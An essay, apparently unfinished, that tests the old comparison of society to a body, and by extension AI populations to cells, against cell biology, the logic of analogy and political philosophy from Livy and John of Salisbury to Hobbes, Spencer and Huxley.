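# Bodies as models for societies and AI populations: how organisms suppress rebellious cells, and whether the comparison holds

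## What the comparison claims and the biology it needs

People have long compared a society to a living body, with its members as the cells. Now and then a cell stops responding to the signals that hold the others in check and multiplies without limit, and the body kills it. Some conclude that a society may, and should, deal with its own rebels in the same way. Writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted the comparison. Some compare AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to cells, and some compare one powerful AI to a tumour. The online essay *superintelligence is cancer* casts human civilisation as the body and says that cancers often kill their hosts despite the immune system, which destroys infected and abnormal cells.

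Biologists also make the comparison in reverse, comparing bodies to societies. *Cancer as a Microevolutionary Process*, a section of a standard textbook (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002), describes an animal's body as a society or ecosystem whose members are cells. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* presents a humpback whale as a gigantic society of cooperating cells, and cancer as what happens when some of them break the rules. In *Principles of cooperation across systems* (2015), Athena Aktipis, who studies cooperation in both cells and people, writes that she often thinks about the two "interchangeably". Crespi and Summers (2005) report that molecular biologists have long spoken of selection among "renegade" cells.

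"Renegade" and "rule-breaker" are words for people that biologists applied to cells because they were vivid. A political writer who reads that bodies suppress renegades shouldn't take this as a finding about how nature treats rebels, because the word already compares the cells to rebels. Any support for the likeness has to come from the mechanisms that the words describe.

A component is one member of a collective, whether a cell, an insect, a person or an AI agent. A cheater is a component that gains by breaking rules the collective depends on. For a cell, such a rule might be "divide only when a growth signal arrives", and the cell can break it without intending anything. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, define cheating among cells as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheater an advantage in fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing.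 They do not use the term to mean an evolved strategy.

### Cells, genes and clones

A cell is the smallest living unit of a body. Cells take in nutrients and respond to chemical signals, and many types can divide in two. *The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells of some 400 types. Roughly 29 trillion of these are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus. The other 7 trillion or so are the relevant ones here because they have a nucleus, which holds the DNA, the long molecule that a cell copies when it divides. A gene is a stretch of DNA that typically serves as the template for a protein.

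DNA copying goes wrong at a low but steady rate, and a lasting change in the sequence is called a mutation. Alberts and colleagues estimate that a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, with about 10⁻⁶ spontaneous mutations per gene per division. At that rate, every gene mutates about 10¹⁰ (ten billion) times in one person's life. They observe that the puzzle is why cancer occurs so infrequently.

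A clone is a set of cells that descend from a single cell and carry the same genes, apart from mutations that have arisen since. An animal's body is a clone, since all its cells descend from one fertilised egg. Early in the animal's development, these cells separate into two groups. The germ line consists of the cells that can give rise to sperm or eggs and so pass genes to the next generation. The soma consists of all the other cells, including those of the skin and brain.

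Somatic cells work, stop dividing or die as the body requires, and their lineages end when the body does. Alberts and colleagues explain this self-sacrifice by noting that the germ cells carry the same genes, so a liver cell that serves the body helps pass copies of its own genes to the next generation. This is the standard explanation of why cells cooperate so thoroughly, and it depends on their common descent.

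### Selection at two levels

Natural selection can occur in any population whose members differ in ways that affect how well they survive and reproduce, if their offspring inherit those differences. *Cancer stem cells as ‘units of selection’* (2012) takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Whole animals meet them, and so can the cells inside one animal, because mutation makes cells differ, division passes the differences on, and some mutations let a cell divide faster or live longer than its neighbours.

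Selection among organisms and selection among the cells within them often favour opposite traits. According to the essay *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025), the first has produced many mechanisms that suppress tumours, while the second favours proliferation and survival, and so cancer. The two also operate over different timescales. Selection among somatic cells starts afresh in each body and, apart from a few contagious animal cancers, ends when that body dies. The effects of selection among bodies accumulate over millions of years, but this selection acts weakly on what happens after an animal has finished reproducing. Aktipis concludes that bodies suppress cheating cells just strongly enough, and for just long enough, to reach reproductive age.

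Some researchers have doubted that selection acts among the cells of a healthy body. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (2017) questions whether cells in a modern animal can easily become a Darwinian population, even if selection at several levels shaped the first multicellular organisms. This was a fair objection at the time, but sequencing methods that can detect a mutation in a single DNA molecule have since made it possible to look for such selection directly.

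Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, collected cheek swabs by post from 1,042 volunteers with a median age of 68. To test for selection, they compared mutations that alter a protein with mutations in the same gene that do not. If a gene has no effect on a cell's success, the two kinds should occur in the proportion that chance predicts. An excess of protein-altering mutations means cells carrying them have left more descendants than their neighbours. They found this excess in 46 genes in the lining of the mouth. Cells there gain roughly 18 to 23 single-letter changes a year, and in older people 10–20% of these cells carry a driver mutation, one that gives the cell an advantage in growth or survival.

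Other tissues show a similar pattern. According to the review *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (2026), sensitive tests find expanded mutant clones in the blood of nearly everyone over 75. *Context-dependent selection sculpts mutational landscapes in the normal lung* (2026), a study of 202 people, links ageing, smoking and cancer drugs to the spread of particular mutations.

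So selection among cells does occur in healthy bodies, but a cell lineage that gains an advantage need not harm the whole. Around 90% of the mutations in the cheek samples appeared in fewer than one in a thousand copies of the relevant DNA, so most of these clones are minute. Clones with driver mutations in the genes *NOTCH1* and *TP53* both outgrow their neighbours, but only the *TP53* clones are a marked danger to the body. In donors aged 65 to 85, about 10% of cheek cells carry a driver mutation in *NOTCH1*, and 16% of head and neck cancers have a mutation in it. For *TP53* the figures are 3% and 69%. Lawson and colleagues infer that *NOTCH1* clones are about as likely to become cancerous as ordinary cells, whereas *TP53* mutations promote tumours.

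Cells also compete in the germ line, where the winners' mutations can harm children not yet conceived. *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* (2025) covers 81 samples from men aged 24 to 75 and identifies 40 genes in which mutations help sperm-producing cells outcompete others. Most of these genes are linked to developmental disorders or a predisposition to cancer in children. The competition raises the risk of known disease-causing mutations two- to threefold, and 3–5% of sperm from middle-aged and older men carry a harmful mutation in their protein-coding DNA. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* (2026) counts only known driver mutations and estimates that 0.35% of sperm carry one at age 30 and 2.0% at age 60.

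### How an argument from analogy works

The claim is that a person stands to a society as a cell stands to a body. The psychologist Dedre Gentner defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike (Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*). By this definition, the comparison can hold even though a person resembles a liver cell in almost no respect.

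In an argument from analogy, as *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has a further feature, from which we infer that the target has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty. In a 1966 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, and vertical relations connect items within a column, for instance as cause and effect.

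Features that the source and target share form the positive analogy, and known differences form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source whose counterpart in the target is still unknown. These terms are usually credited to Hesse, though John Maynard Keynes introduced similar terms in 1921. The table below applies them to the body and a human society.

| | Body (source) | Society (target) |
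|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Many components divide the work and depend on one another | The same |
| Negative analogy | Components form a clone; somatic cells leave no descendants beyond the body | Members differ genetically, and many have children |
| Neutral analogy | Killing cheaters helps to preserve the whole | Unknown: this is what the argument tries to infer |

Counting the entries in the top row and subtracting those in the middle row doesn't show whether the comparison holds. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do. As *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn, 2021) explains, any two things share some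 property. An apple is like a pear in being a fruit and like a tennis ball in being round. An inference therefore needs a background hypothesis that links the shared property to the one being transferred, and the conclusion is about as credible as that hypothesis.

Here the hypothesis would be something like "a collective of interdependent components lasts longer if it destroys the ones that break its rules". This is a very broad claim, and facts about bodies alone cannot establish it.

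Hesse required that the source's features be causally connected, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Her example was the theory of heat as a fluid. Fluids are conserved, and when heat turned out not to be, the analogy was no longer justified. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher of science, shifted the emphasis to how the analogy is used. On his account, someone using an analogy must first say exactly why the feature holds in the source, and then ask whether the target lacks anything that explanation depends on. It does not matter here that citizens lack membranes, but it may be critical that the cells of a body form a clone, because this explains how a cell can die for the body while copies of its genes live on.

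### Illustrating, suggesting, justifying

Walliser and colleagues distinguish between analogies used to teach, to suggest ideas and to argue. The body comparison has been used in all three ways, which require very different amounts of evidence.

A comparison used as an illustration needs to be accurate only on the point it illustrates. For example, a student may learn from the phrase "a society of cells" that cells exchange signals, which is true regardless of how societies work.

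The body can also suggest a hypothesis or a design, as when an engineer studies immune cells before writing software to detect intruders. This use needs little evidence at the start, because the analogy only has to give a reason to investigate. The idea then needs testing in the target itself. The encyclopedia recounts how in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect he knew only from morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans confirmed this. The similarity to morphine was enough to justify those tests, but not to justify prescribing the drug without them.

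Justifying a policy is far more demanding. Its defender has to show that the policy would work in a society, what harm and expense it would involve, and how many false positives (harmless components classed as harmful) it would produce. The defender also needs a moral premise from outside biology, because a body contains no duties. An immune cell neither has nor needs permission to destroy a tumour cell. Analogies between legal cases can carry obligations because the source case already contains a duty. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed reasonable care to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle of its ginger beer. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. Another refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects.

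### The argument in four premises

As a justification, then, the comparison amounts to this:

1. A society is relevantly like an organism.
2. A rebel is relevantly like a cancer cell.
3. Bodies suppress such cells effectively and accurately.
4. What serves a body in this way is permissible and wise in a society.

The conclusion is that societies may and should suppress their rebels as bodies suppress cancer cells, and it depends on all four premises. A writer who drops one can still use the body as an illustration or a source of designs.

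Premise 1, on societies and organisms, depends on what makes a group a single organism. The relevant evidence is how closely the members are related, whether they reproduce separately or through a common route, and how much conflict remains among them. Ant and bee colonies are natural test cases because they fall between a body and a crowd. Studies of how animals and people restrain cheaters show what holds less unified groups together. The question arises again for populations of AI agents, because many of them may run as copies of one model.

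Assessing premise 2 requires knowing how a cancer cell affects the cooperation around it, and whether a dissident, a thief, a striking worker or a misaligned AI agent does anything comparable. A misaligned agent is one whose behaviour departs from what its designers or the people it serves intend.

Testing premise 3 requires measurements. Most of the data come from cell biology and medicine, and cover how damaged cells come to destroy themselves, how many abnormal cells the immune system finds and misses, and how often it attacks healthy tissue. Engineers have also modelled computer defences on immune systems, which makes it possible to check whether the method stays accurate outside a body.

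Premise 4 combines two claims, that suppression is wise and that it is permissible. The first could be true without the second, since a policy can be effective and still wrong. Evidence on whether suppression is wise comes from the drawbacks of policing and from the record of governments and movements that took the comparison literally. Whether it is permissible depends on what the components are. Destroying a skin cell does not wrong it, but a person has interests of her own and can give reasons for rebelling, some of which may be good. It is an open question whether an AI agent is more like the cell or the person in this respect.

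## Society as a body in political thought

Writers who compared society to a body long matched citizens with organs or limbs, because nobody knew before the nineteenth century that bodies consist of cells. They described a rebel as a hand that refused to work or a diseased limb. Greek poets described cities as wounded or pregnant in the sixth century BC, and Roman writers later gave the state nerves, blood and limbs. Writers who drew political conclusions from the comparison disagreed about what it implied for rebels.

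### The belly and the members

The Roman historian Livy tells the best-known version. Around 494 BC Rome's common citizens, the plebeians, left the city in protest at how the patricians, the hereditary upper class, treated them. Many plebeians were deep in debt. The senate sent Menenius Agrippa to their camp, where he told them a fable. The other parts of a body grew angry that they did all the work while the belly sat idle and enjoyed what they brought. To starve it into submission, they agreed that the hands would carry no food to the mouth, the mouth would accept none and the teeth would chew none. But the whole body wasted away, and they realised that the belly had been feeding them too, by digesting the food and sending it back through the veins as blood.

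Menenius argues that the plebeians depend on a service they cannot see, so they will hurt themselves by withdrawing their labour. He appeals to their self-interest, and nobody in the fable punishes the hands. His argument works only if the patricians return something comparable to the blood the belly supplies, and a plebeian in debt might doubt that they do. Kawanabe Kyosai reversed the fable in a Japanese print of the 1870s, in which the belly wears a tie labelled "Financier" and smokes a pipe while the other body parts crawl on the floor.

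Livy's narrative also differs from the fable, in which the members gain nothing from their strike. The plebeians won tribunes, officers of their own who could protect them against the consuls and whom nobody could lawfully harm.

### John of Salisbury and the tyrannical head

John of Salisbury, an English churchman, developed the image in far more detail in his *Policraticus* of about 1159. The prince is the head, the council the heart, and judges and provincial governors the eyes, ears and tongue. Soldiers and officials are the hands. Treasurers are the stomach and intestines, which make the whole body ill if they hoard what they take in. The peasants are the feet, and John concludes that the head owes them special care because they walk on the ground and meet the most stones. The clergy are the soul, which governs the head, so the prince is subject to God and to God's ministers.

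Christ told his followers to pluck out an eye that caused them to sin, and John applies this to the state. He says the prince should cut off and destroy any member that endangers the faith or public safety, to keep the rest safe. His reasoning is close to the modern argument about cancer cells, which were first described seven centuries later.

But John allows violence against the head as well. He distinguishes a prince, who rules by law, from a tyrant, who rules by force, and calls it just to kill a tyrant. He adds that the killer must not be bound to the tyrant by an oath and must not use poison. He also considers prayer the safest remedy, and scholars still disagree about how far he meant to recommend killing tyrants.

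John justifies killing a tyrant on legal grounds, arguing that a tyrant disarms the laws, so the laws may take up arms against him. The comparison with a body cannot support this, because an animal dies when it loses its head. John then adjusts the image to fit, giving the tyrant's state a wicked body of its own, with corrupt priests for a soul and violent soldiers for hands.

### Hobbes's diseases of a commonwealth

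Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after the English civil wars, and drew nearly the opposite lesson about tyrants. His introduction describes the state as an artificial man, in whom concord is health, sedition is sickness and civil war is death. Chapter 29 lists things that weaken or destroy a state and compares many of them to illnesses, including those below.

| Fault in the state | Illness | The link Hobbes draws |
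|---|---|---|
| The founders give the sovereign too little power | A defect from conception | The weakness was there from the start and breaks out later |
| People read ancient books that praise the killing of tyrants | The bite of a rabid dog | The victim is thirsty but dreads water; such readers need a strong monarch but dread one |
| A church claims authority to rival the sovereign's | Epilepsy | Something other than the soul moves the limbs |
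| Separate bodies hold the powers to tax, command and make laws | A second man growing out of a man's side | One state contains several independent wills |
| Subjects resist taxes because they think their property wholly their own | Ague, a fever with shivering | An obstruction stops blood from reaching the heart |
| Monopolies collect the state's money in a few hands | Pleurisy | Blood gathers in the wrong place and inflames it |
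| There are too many corporations | Worms in the gut | Small states live inside the large one |

Most of these diseases are doctrines and institutions, and the cures are a better constitution and better teaching. For instance, Hobbes wants discreet teachers to supply correctives to the books on tyrannicide. In chapter 28 he does allow a sovereign to treat rebels without mercy, but on grounds unrelated to disease. He argues that a rebel has renounced his subjection and returned to a state of war, so the sovereign may deal with him as an enemy, outside the limits that apply to lawful punishment.

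The illnesses add little to Hobbes's case, because his belief that divided sovereignty leads to civil war rests on his views about human motives and the agreement that creates a state. A reader who rejects those views will see no disease in a parliament that controls taxes. Hobbes also blames people, as the makers of the state, when it collapses from internal disorder, which treats the collapse as a result of bad construction.

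### The state of cells

After Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed in 1838 and 1839 that plants and animals consist of cells, biologists began to borrow political ideas to describe organisms. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow used these ideas most fully. In the 1850s he described the body as a state made up of cells, each alive in its own right but dependent on the others. He said the cells had equal rights but not equal abilities. From this he argued that life is not located in any single part of the body, such as the blood or the nerves. He saw disease as the life of cells under altered conditions, and thought doctors should look for the particular cells affected.

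Virchow was a liberal who had stood on the barricades in Berlin in 1848. Earlier that year he had investigated a typhus epidemic among the poor of Upper Silesia and recommended democracy, education and prosperity, among other remedies. In both medicine and politics, he looked for what was wrong with the conditions in which sick people lived. But he already held these political convictions when he described the body as a free state, so his biology can't count as independent evidence for them.

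Virchow's former student Ernst Haeckel also described organisms as states made up of cells, but he assigned them different forms of government. He compared a plant to a republic, because it has no governing organ, and a higher animal to a monarchy, in which the cells of the nervous system rule the rest. In 1877 Virchow publicly warned against teaching evolution in schools as established fact and suggested that socialists might exploit it. Haeckel publicly replied that natural selection was, if anything, aristocratic, because few succeed and many perish.

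Medicine also took some of its vocabulary of defence from politics. Ed Cohen, a cultural theorist, traces the history of the word "immunity" in *A Body Worth Defending* (2009). In Roman law, *immunitas* was exemption from a public burden such as a tax or compulsory service. The word remained mainly a legal and political term for most of the next two thousand years. Medicine adopted it widely only in the late nineteenth century, when Elie Metchnikoff put thorns into transparent starfish larvae, saw mobile cells gather around the thorns, and interpreted this as the animal defending itself.

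Cohen argues that the medical idea of immunity combined two separate political ideas, legal immunity and self-defence. A person with legal immunity has no need to fight the tax collector, because the law has already excused him. Self-defence means fighting off an attacker, and Hobbes had treated it as a natural right that exists before any law. As with "renegade" cells, anyone who argues that states should defend themselves because bodies do is relying on a description of the body that was already partly political.

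### Spencer's likenesses and unlikenesses

Earlier writers mostly picked the resemblances that suited them. The philosopher Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), set out both sides. He found four ways in which societies resemble organisms:

1. They start small and grow, some of them to ten thousand times their original size.
2. Their structure becomes more complex as they grow.
3. Their parts come to depend on one another, until none can live without the rest.
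4. The whole outlives its members, which are born, work and die while it continues.

He then listed four differences. A society has no definite outer shape. Its members are scattered rather than joined in continuous living tissue, and they move about, whereas most cells stay in place. Every member of a society has feeling, but in an animal only one special tissue does.

Spencer argued that the first three differences were smaller than they seem. Many plants and simple animals also have vague outlines, and some organisms consist of cells scattered through a jelly. Citizens may travel in private life, but a farmer or manufacturer generally carries on his trade in one place. Spencer also tried to play down the fourth difference, claiming without evidence that labouring people feel less than the educated. But he still called it "a tolerably decided contrast" and drew his main moral conclusion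 from it.

He reasoned that the other parts of an animal rightly serve its nervous system, because pleasure and pain occur there. A society is different because "the community as a whole has no corporate consciousness". Only its individual members can feel happiness or misery. He concluded that the state exists only for the sake of its citizens, and that nobody may sacrifice their welfare to a supposed benefit of the state.

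This argument starts from a difference between bodies and societies and adds the moral premise that welfare belongs to whatever can feel. Spencer accepted all four likenesses, including mutual dependence, but still denied that a society may treat people as a body treats its parts.

Spencer drew a second political lesson from the essay's account of growth. Nobody ordered Lancashire to make cotton or Staffordshire to make pottery. The division of labour arose as people pursued their own wants, often in spite of legislation, and Spencer concluded that societies grow and are not manufactured. The rest of the essay lists many parallels between societies and bodies. Traders correspond to blood vessels and telegraph wires to nerves, and Parliament does roughly what a brain does by averaging the interests of the different classes.

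Here too, biologists and social thinkers borrowed from each other. Spencer notes that naturalists took the phrase "physiological division of labour" from economics. He later called an ordinary organism "a nation of units", many of them fairly independent, to make it easier to think of a nation as an organism.

### Huxley's objection and Spencer's reply

Spencer wanted a government that did little beyond preventing aggression and enforcing contracts. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley thought this conflicted with Spencer's comparison of society to a body. His address *Administrative Nihilism* (1871), given soon after Parliament legislated for public elementary schools, answers people who believed the state should act only as a policeman. Huxley accepts Spencer's parallels, then asks what would follow if they showed how a state should be run.

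Huxley asks what would happen if each muscle denied the nervous system any right to interfere with it, except to stop it from hindering another muscle, and if every gland and cell made the same claim. He answers that the body would collapse, and that its sovereign power in fact "rules the individual components with a rod of iron". He jokes that blood corpuscles can't hold a public meeting without someone accusing them of "congestion", and that the brain at once calls for the surgeon's steel. He concludes that the analogy, if it counts for anything, favours far more government than Britain had, and more than he wanted.

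Huxley meant this conclusion as a warning to those who relied on the analogy, and didn't adopt it himself. He didn't base his own case on the analogy because it left out deep differences between organisms and societies. Independent creatures don't join together to form a higher animal, but a society, he thought, rests on an agreement, spoken or unspoken, in which each member gives up some freedom for the benefits of association. He preferred to compare society to a molecule, whose atoms keep their own powers while combined.

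Huxley stretched the meaning of "agreement", though, by claiming that even a slave works under a contract with his owner. If a contract can cover slavery, it is little evidence of consent. His case for state action is stronger where it relies on ordinary consequences. He argued that a neighbour whose foul drains expose him to typhoid restricts his freedom as much as one who threatens him with a pistol, so even a state that only protects liberty may regulate drains.

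Spencer replied in the *Fortnightly Review* in December 1871. He distinguished positive regulation, which directs what someone does, from negative regulation, which only restrains him. Telling a farmer how to plough is positive regulation, while stopping him from taking his neighbour's crops is negative. Spencer also divided the body into two systems. The limbs and senses deal with the outside world and need quick central command, as an army does. The gut, heart and liver have their own nerves and largely manage themselves, as industry does.

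Spencer drew his evidence from physiology. Digestion and circulation continue during sleep. A cold-blooded animal's heart beats for some time after it is removed, and experimenters reportedly cut out a rabbit's liver and kept it secreting bile by passing blood through it. Such organs need blood in proportion to their work, and Spencer compared this supply to courts that make sure people receive the payment they were promised. The Spectator reported in 1875 that he "urgently presses" a limit on government from this reasoning. Huxley answered that he could see little difference between purely negative administration and administrative nihilism. He also said recent research had shown that the brain and spinal cord influence the internal organs more than Spencer allowed.

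Neither man's physiology explains how a body deals with a rebellious cell. Spencer claimed that if cells followed their "interests", which he limited to growing and multiplying, the general welfare would be "tolerably well secured". The *TP53* clones described earlier are a counterexample, because their growth raises the risk of cancer. But the brain does not order the destruction of a tumour cell either, and much of the control is local, in the cell itself and its neighbours.

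### Opposite policies from one image

If the same image supports both more government and less, it may seem to support neither. Spencer had used a version of this objection against Plato, who matched the classes of a city with faculties of the mind, and Hobbes, who matched the offices of a state with parts of the body. He said that these analogies "cancel each other", but he also thought that their recurrence gave some reason to suspect a real likeness behind them.

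The objection is too strong as a general rule. Two doctors may draw opposite conclusions from an X-ray that plainly shows a fracture, because one has misread it or is relying on another belief about the patient. To find out whether the image is at fault, we have to find the step where the two arguments first differ.

Spencer and Huxley disagreed about how far the brain governs the other organs, which physiologists can investigate. They also disagreed, in effect, about whether a school system is more like a muscle or a gut, which physiology can't settle. We would have to find out whether schools do well without central direction, and once we knew that, the comparison with organs would be unnecessary. Spencer's own reply uses evidence of this kind, about cities rather than organs. He says that private enterprise gave London a good water supply in the seventeenth century, while Berlin waited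 until an English company undertook the work in 1845.

So the objection works against anyone who uses the image to justify a policy, but it is much weaker against using the image as a source of ideas. One reasonable hypothesis about governments is that some activities need command while others need only protection. Spencer could illustrate this with the nervous system, then test it on trade and waterworks.

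The same difficulty is sharper in the treatment of rebels. In Menenius's fable, the hands that go on strike need an explanation, while John's diseased member needs amputation. A writer has to decide which of these the rebels resemble before applying the comparison, and that decision already settles how they should be treated. Evidence about the rebels might justify it, such as what they have done, whether their complaint is true and what would happen if they got their way.

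The objection does not affect Spencer's argument from feeling, which never depended on the resemblance between a society and a body. Huxley did not dispute the argument's conclusion either, since he took the purpose of government to be the good of mankind, which he defined as the happiness each person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's. Someone could still reject the argument by holding that a nation has a good of its own, separate from the good of its members. A person who accepts it may restrain a violent rebel to protect the people the rebel would hurt, but must show that there are such people and cannot appeal to the health of the whole instead.

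## What makes a group a single organism

Spencer's four likenesses describe how organisms look and grow, but don't explain why their parts work for the whole. Biologists now treat that question as central, because the parts of every organism descend from things that once lived and reproduced separately. A society is like an organism in the sense relevant to premise 1 only if something similar keeps its members working for the whole.

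### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Somatic cells can die for the body because the germ cells carry the same genes, and in 1964 the biologist William Hamilton turned this kind of reasoning into a general rule. A gene for helping can spread if the individuals that benefit are likely to carry it too, and if their extra offspring make up for the copies the helper loses. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours help when

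*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their relatedness.

Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. Suppose one in ten copies of some gene is of type A, and a woman inherits A from her mother. Her brother has a 50% chance of inheriting the same copy. If he gets their mother's other copy, it still has a 10% chance of being A, so his overall chance of getting A from her is 55%. A stranger's chance of getting A from his own mother is 10%, and a clone of the woman has a 100% chance of sharing hers. The brother is halfway between them, so his relatedness to his sister is 0.5.

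Now suppose that an act of help leaves the helper with three fewer offspring and the recipient with five more:

| Recipient | *r* | *rb* | Does selection favour the help? | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone-mate | 1 | 5 | Yes, since 5 > 3 | More than 3 |
| Full sibling | 0.5 | 2.5 | No, since 2.5 < 3 | More than 6 |
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | No | No benefit is enough |

Among clone-mates, selection favours any sacrifice, even death, that benefits the others more than it harms the one making it. It never favours a sacrifice for a stranger that leaves the helper worse off overall. Strangers can still cooperate, because a helper may lose nothing overall if the recipient later returns the favour. Much human cooperation works this way.

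### Why a body starts from one cell

Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that animal development reflects old conflicts between cell lineages. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry then placed the origin of bodies in a longer series of evolutionary transitions in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies. Richard Michod described the change as a transfer of fitness from the parts to the whole. Once some cells specialise in reproducing and others in keeping the group alive, neither kind can carry on a lineage alone.

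An animal could reproduce by breaking off a lump of itself. If 10% of its cells were cheaters, mutants that divide too fast, a lump of 100 cells would contain about ten of them. They would outgrow their neighbours in the new body, and the next lump would contain more. If each new body started from a single cell instead, nine bodies in ten would begin with no cheaters. The tenth would consist entirely of cheaters, with no cooperative cells to exploit, so it would probably die young without passing on the mutation.

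The single-cell bottleneck therefore removes most of the inherited differences among the cells of one body. According to a 2018 Oxford University Press blog post, it is plausible that the cells of any organism that grows from one cell are related closely enough to keep cooperating. The same may be true of organisms that can also reproduce vegetatively, as strawberries do by runners, because they still pass through a single-cell stage often enough.

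New mutations arise as the body grows, but a separate germ line keeps those in somatic cells out of the next generation. Hochberg, Rankin and Taborsky (2008), in *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups*, argue that members of a group with a germ line can come into conflict over resources and over who gets a place in it. While the cells are still genetically identical, it makes no genetic difference which of them gets that place. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a 2023 review, concludes that this is why conflict was absent when multicellular life began, and that conflict mattered only at later stages.

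The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the result de-Darwinization, meaning that the parts lose much of their capacity to evolve independently. The loss is a matter of degree, and the mutant clones in cheek linings and the competition among sperm-producing cells show that human cells have kept some of this capacity.

Human societies do not grow from a single founder in this way. Each generation comes from many couples and inherits their differences. Even a new settlement usually begins with many families, which makes it more like a body that grows from a lump of cells than one that grows from a single egg.

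Insect colonies have begun the transition to a single organism with members much less closely related than clones. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with just one male in her life. A worker in such a colony has an average relatedness of 0.5 to her siblings, the same as to any offspring she might have. Raising a sibling passes on as many copies of her genes as raising a child, so natural selection can favor helping if working together brings even a small advantage. A human citizen's relatedness to her children is also 0.5, but her relatedness to the average fellow citizen is close to zero.

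### Cooperation and conflict as separate scales

Relatedness helps explain how organisms arise, but an organism may not need it. In *Beyond society* (2009), the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed defining an organism by near-unanimous cooperation among its parts, with almost no conflict. They treat high relatedness, growth from a single cell, a separate germ line and even physical contact as inessential.

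Their proposal measures cooperation and conflict separately. As Strassmann explains in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a news release from Rice University, the opposite of high cooperation is an absence of cooperation, and conflict is something else. Two scales give four kinds of group:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organisms, such as a human body, a honeybee colony or a slime-mould aggregate | Societies, such as a human city |
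| **Little cooperation** | Simple groups, such as a clone of aphids feeding side by side | Competitors, such as lions and gazelles |

Whether a group is a single organism depends on how much conflict actually occurs among its members. In their lecture slides *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann treat genetic similarity, interdependence and shared reproduction as explanations of how the parts behave. A group whose members have reasons to fight can still be an organism if they rarely fight.

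A human body is the easiest group to classify as a single organism because its cells and organs divide the work and rarely come into open conflict. The slides set aside conflict between genes within a cell when they classify the body this way.

A honeybee colony is a superorganism, a group of organisms that cooperate so much and conflict so little that the group functions as a single organism. Its workers forage, build and nurse for a queen who lays nearly all the eggs. The workers could come into conflict because they have different fathers and can lay eggs of their own, but they seldom lay, partly because other workers police them. The bees are also not physically connected, which Queller had earlier dismissed as "immaterial" in a passage reproduced in Freethought Blogs' *David Queller on individuality*.

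The slime mould *Dictyostelium* forms an organism from cells that were living apart. Its amoebae hunt bacteria alone while food is plentiful. When they starve, they crawl together into a slug, and some of them die to form a stalk that lifts the others as spores. The slug does not grow from a single cell and may contain several genetic strains, so it has more potential for conflict than an animal's body. *Contextual organismality* (Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which slugs with more internal conflict moved less well.

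Queller and Strassmann do not count a city as an organism. Just feeding its inhabitants takes a great deal of cooperation, but they judge the city "far too full of conflicts". Its people compete for jobs, housing and power, and some steal from or kill others.

In *Human societal development* (2023), the ecologist Yohay Carmel presents the best evidence that societies are nevertheless becoming more like organisms. Carmel tracks the largest political unit at each point over the last 12,000 years and finds that its population has grown from hundreds to more than a billion. Early human groups had perhaps two to four distinct occupations, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, and a current American list has 5,412. With so much specialisation, hardly any small group could now leave and survive entirely on its own. Carmel found the same growth, specialisation and inseparability in the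 origins of bodies and insect colonies, and suggests that human society is undergoing a similar transition.

These figures are good evidence of interdependence, which was already Spencer's third likeness, but they don't measure conflict. A city with 5,000 occupations may have more cooperation than a band of foragers but just as much conflict, so it would rank higher on only one of Queller and Strassmann's two scales. Carmel predicts that societies will win a growing share of their disputes with individuals, and suggests testing this by surveying court outcomes. But a state may win more cases only because it has become more powerful, even if conflict hasn't declined.

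Queller and Strassmann's definition is a problem for the argument about rebels, because the more rebels a society has, the less it resembles an organism. Premise 1 is therefore weakest where people are most tempted to use it. A defender could reply that organisms have conflicts too. Strassmann's account of organisms, as the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin (2019) reports it, allows for occasional conflict such as tumours. This reply is fair for a lone saboteur, but in a general strike or a civil war a much larger share of the components are in conflict than in any healthy body.

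The defender might reply that suppression would turn the society into an organism. According to Queller and Strassmann, a reduction in conflict did turn more quarrelsome societies into honeybee colonies. But the defender has now given up premise 1. The argument is no longer based on what a society is, but on the goal of becoming an organism, which needs its own justification. The definition doesn't provide one, because it only classifies groups by how much conflict they have, and a city kept quiet by terror would rate well by that measure.

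### Kesebir's five properties

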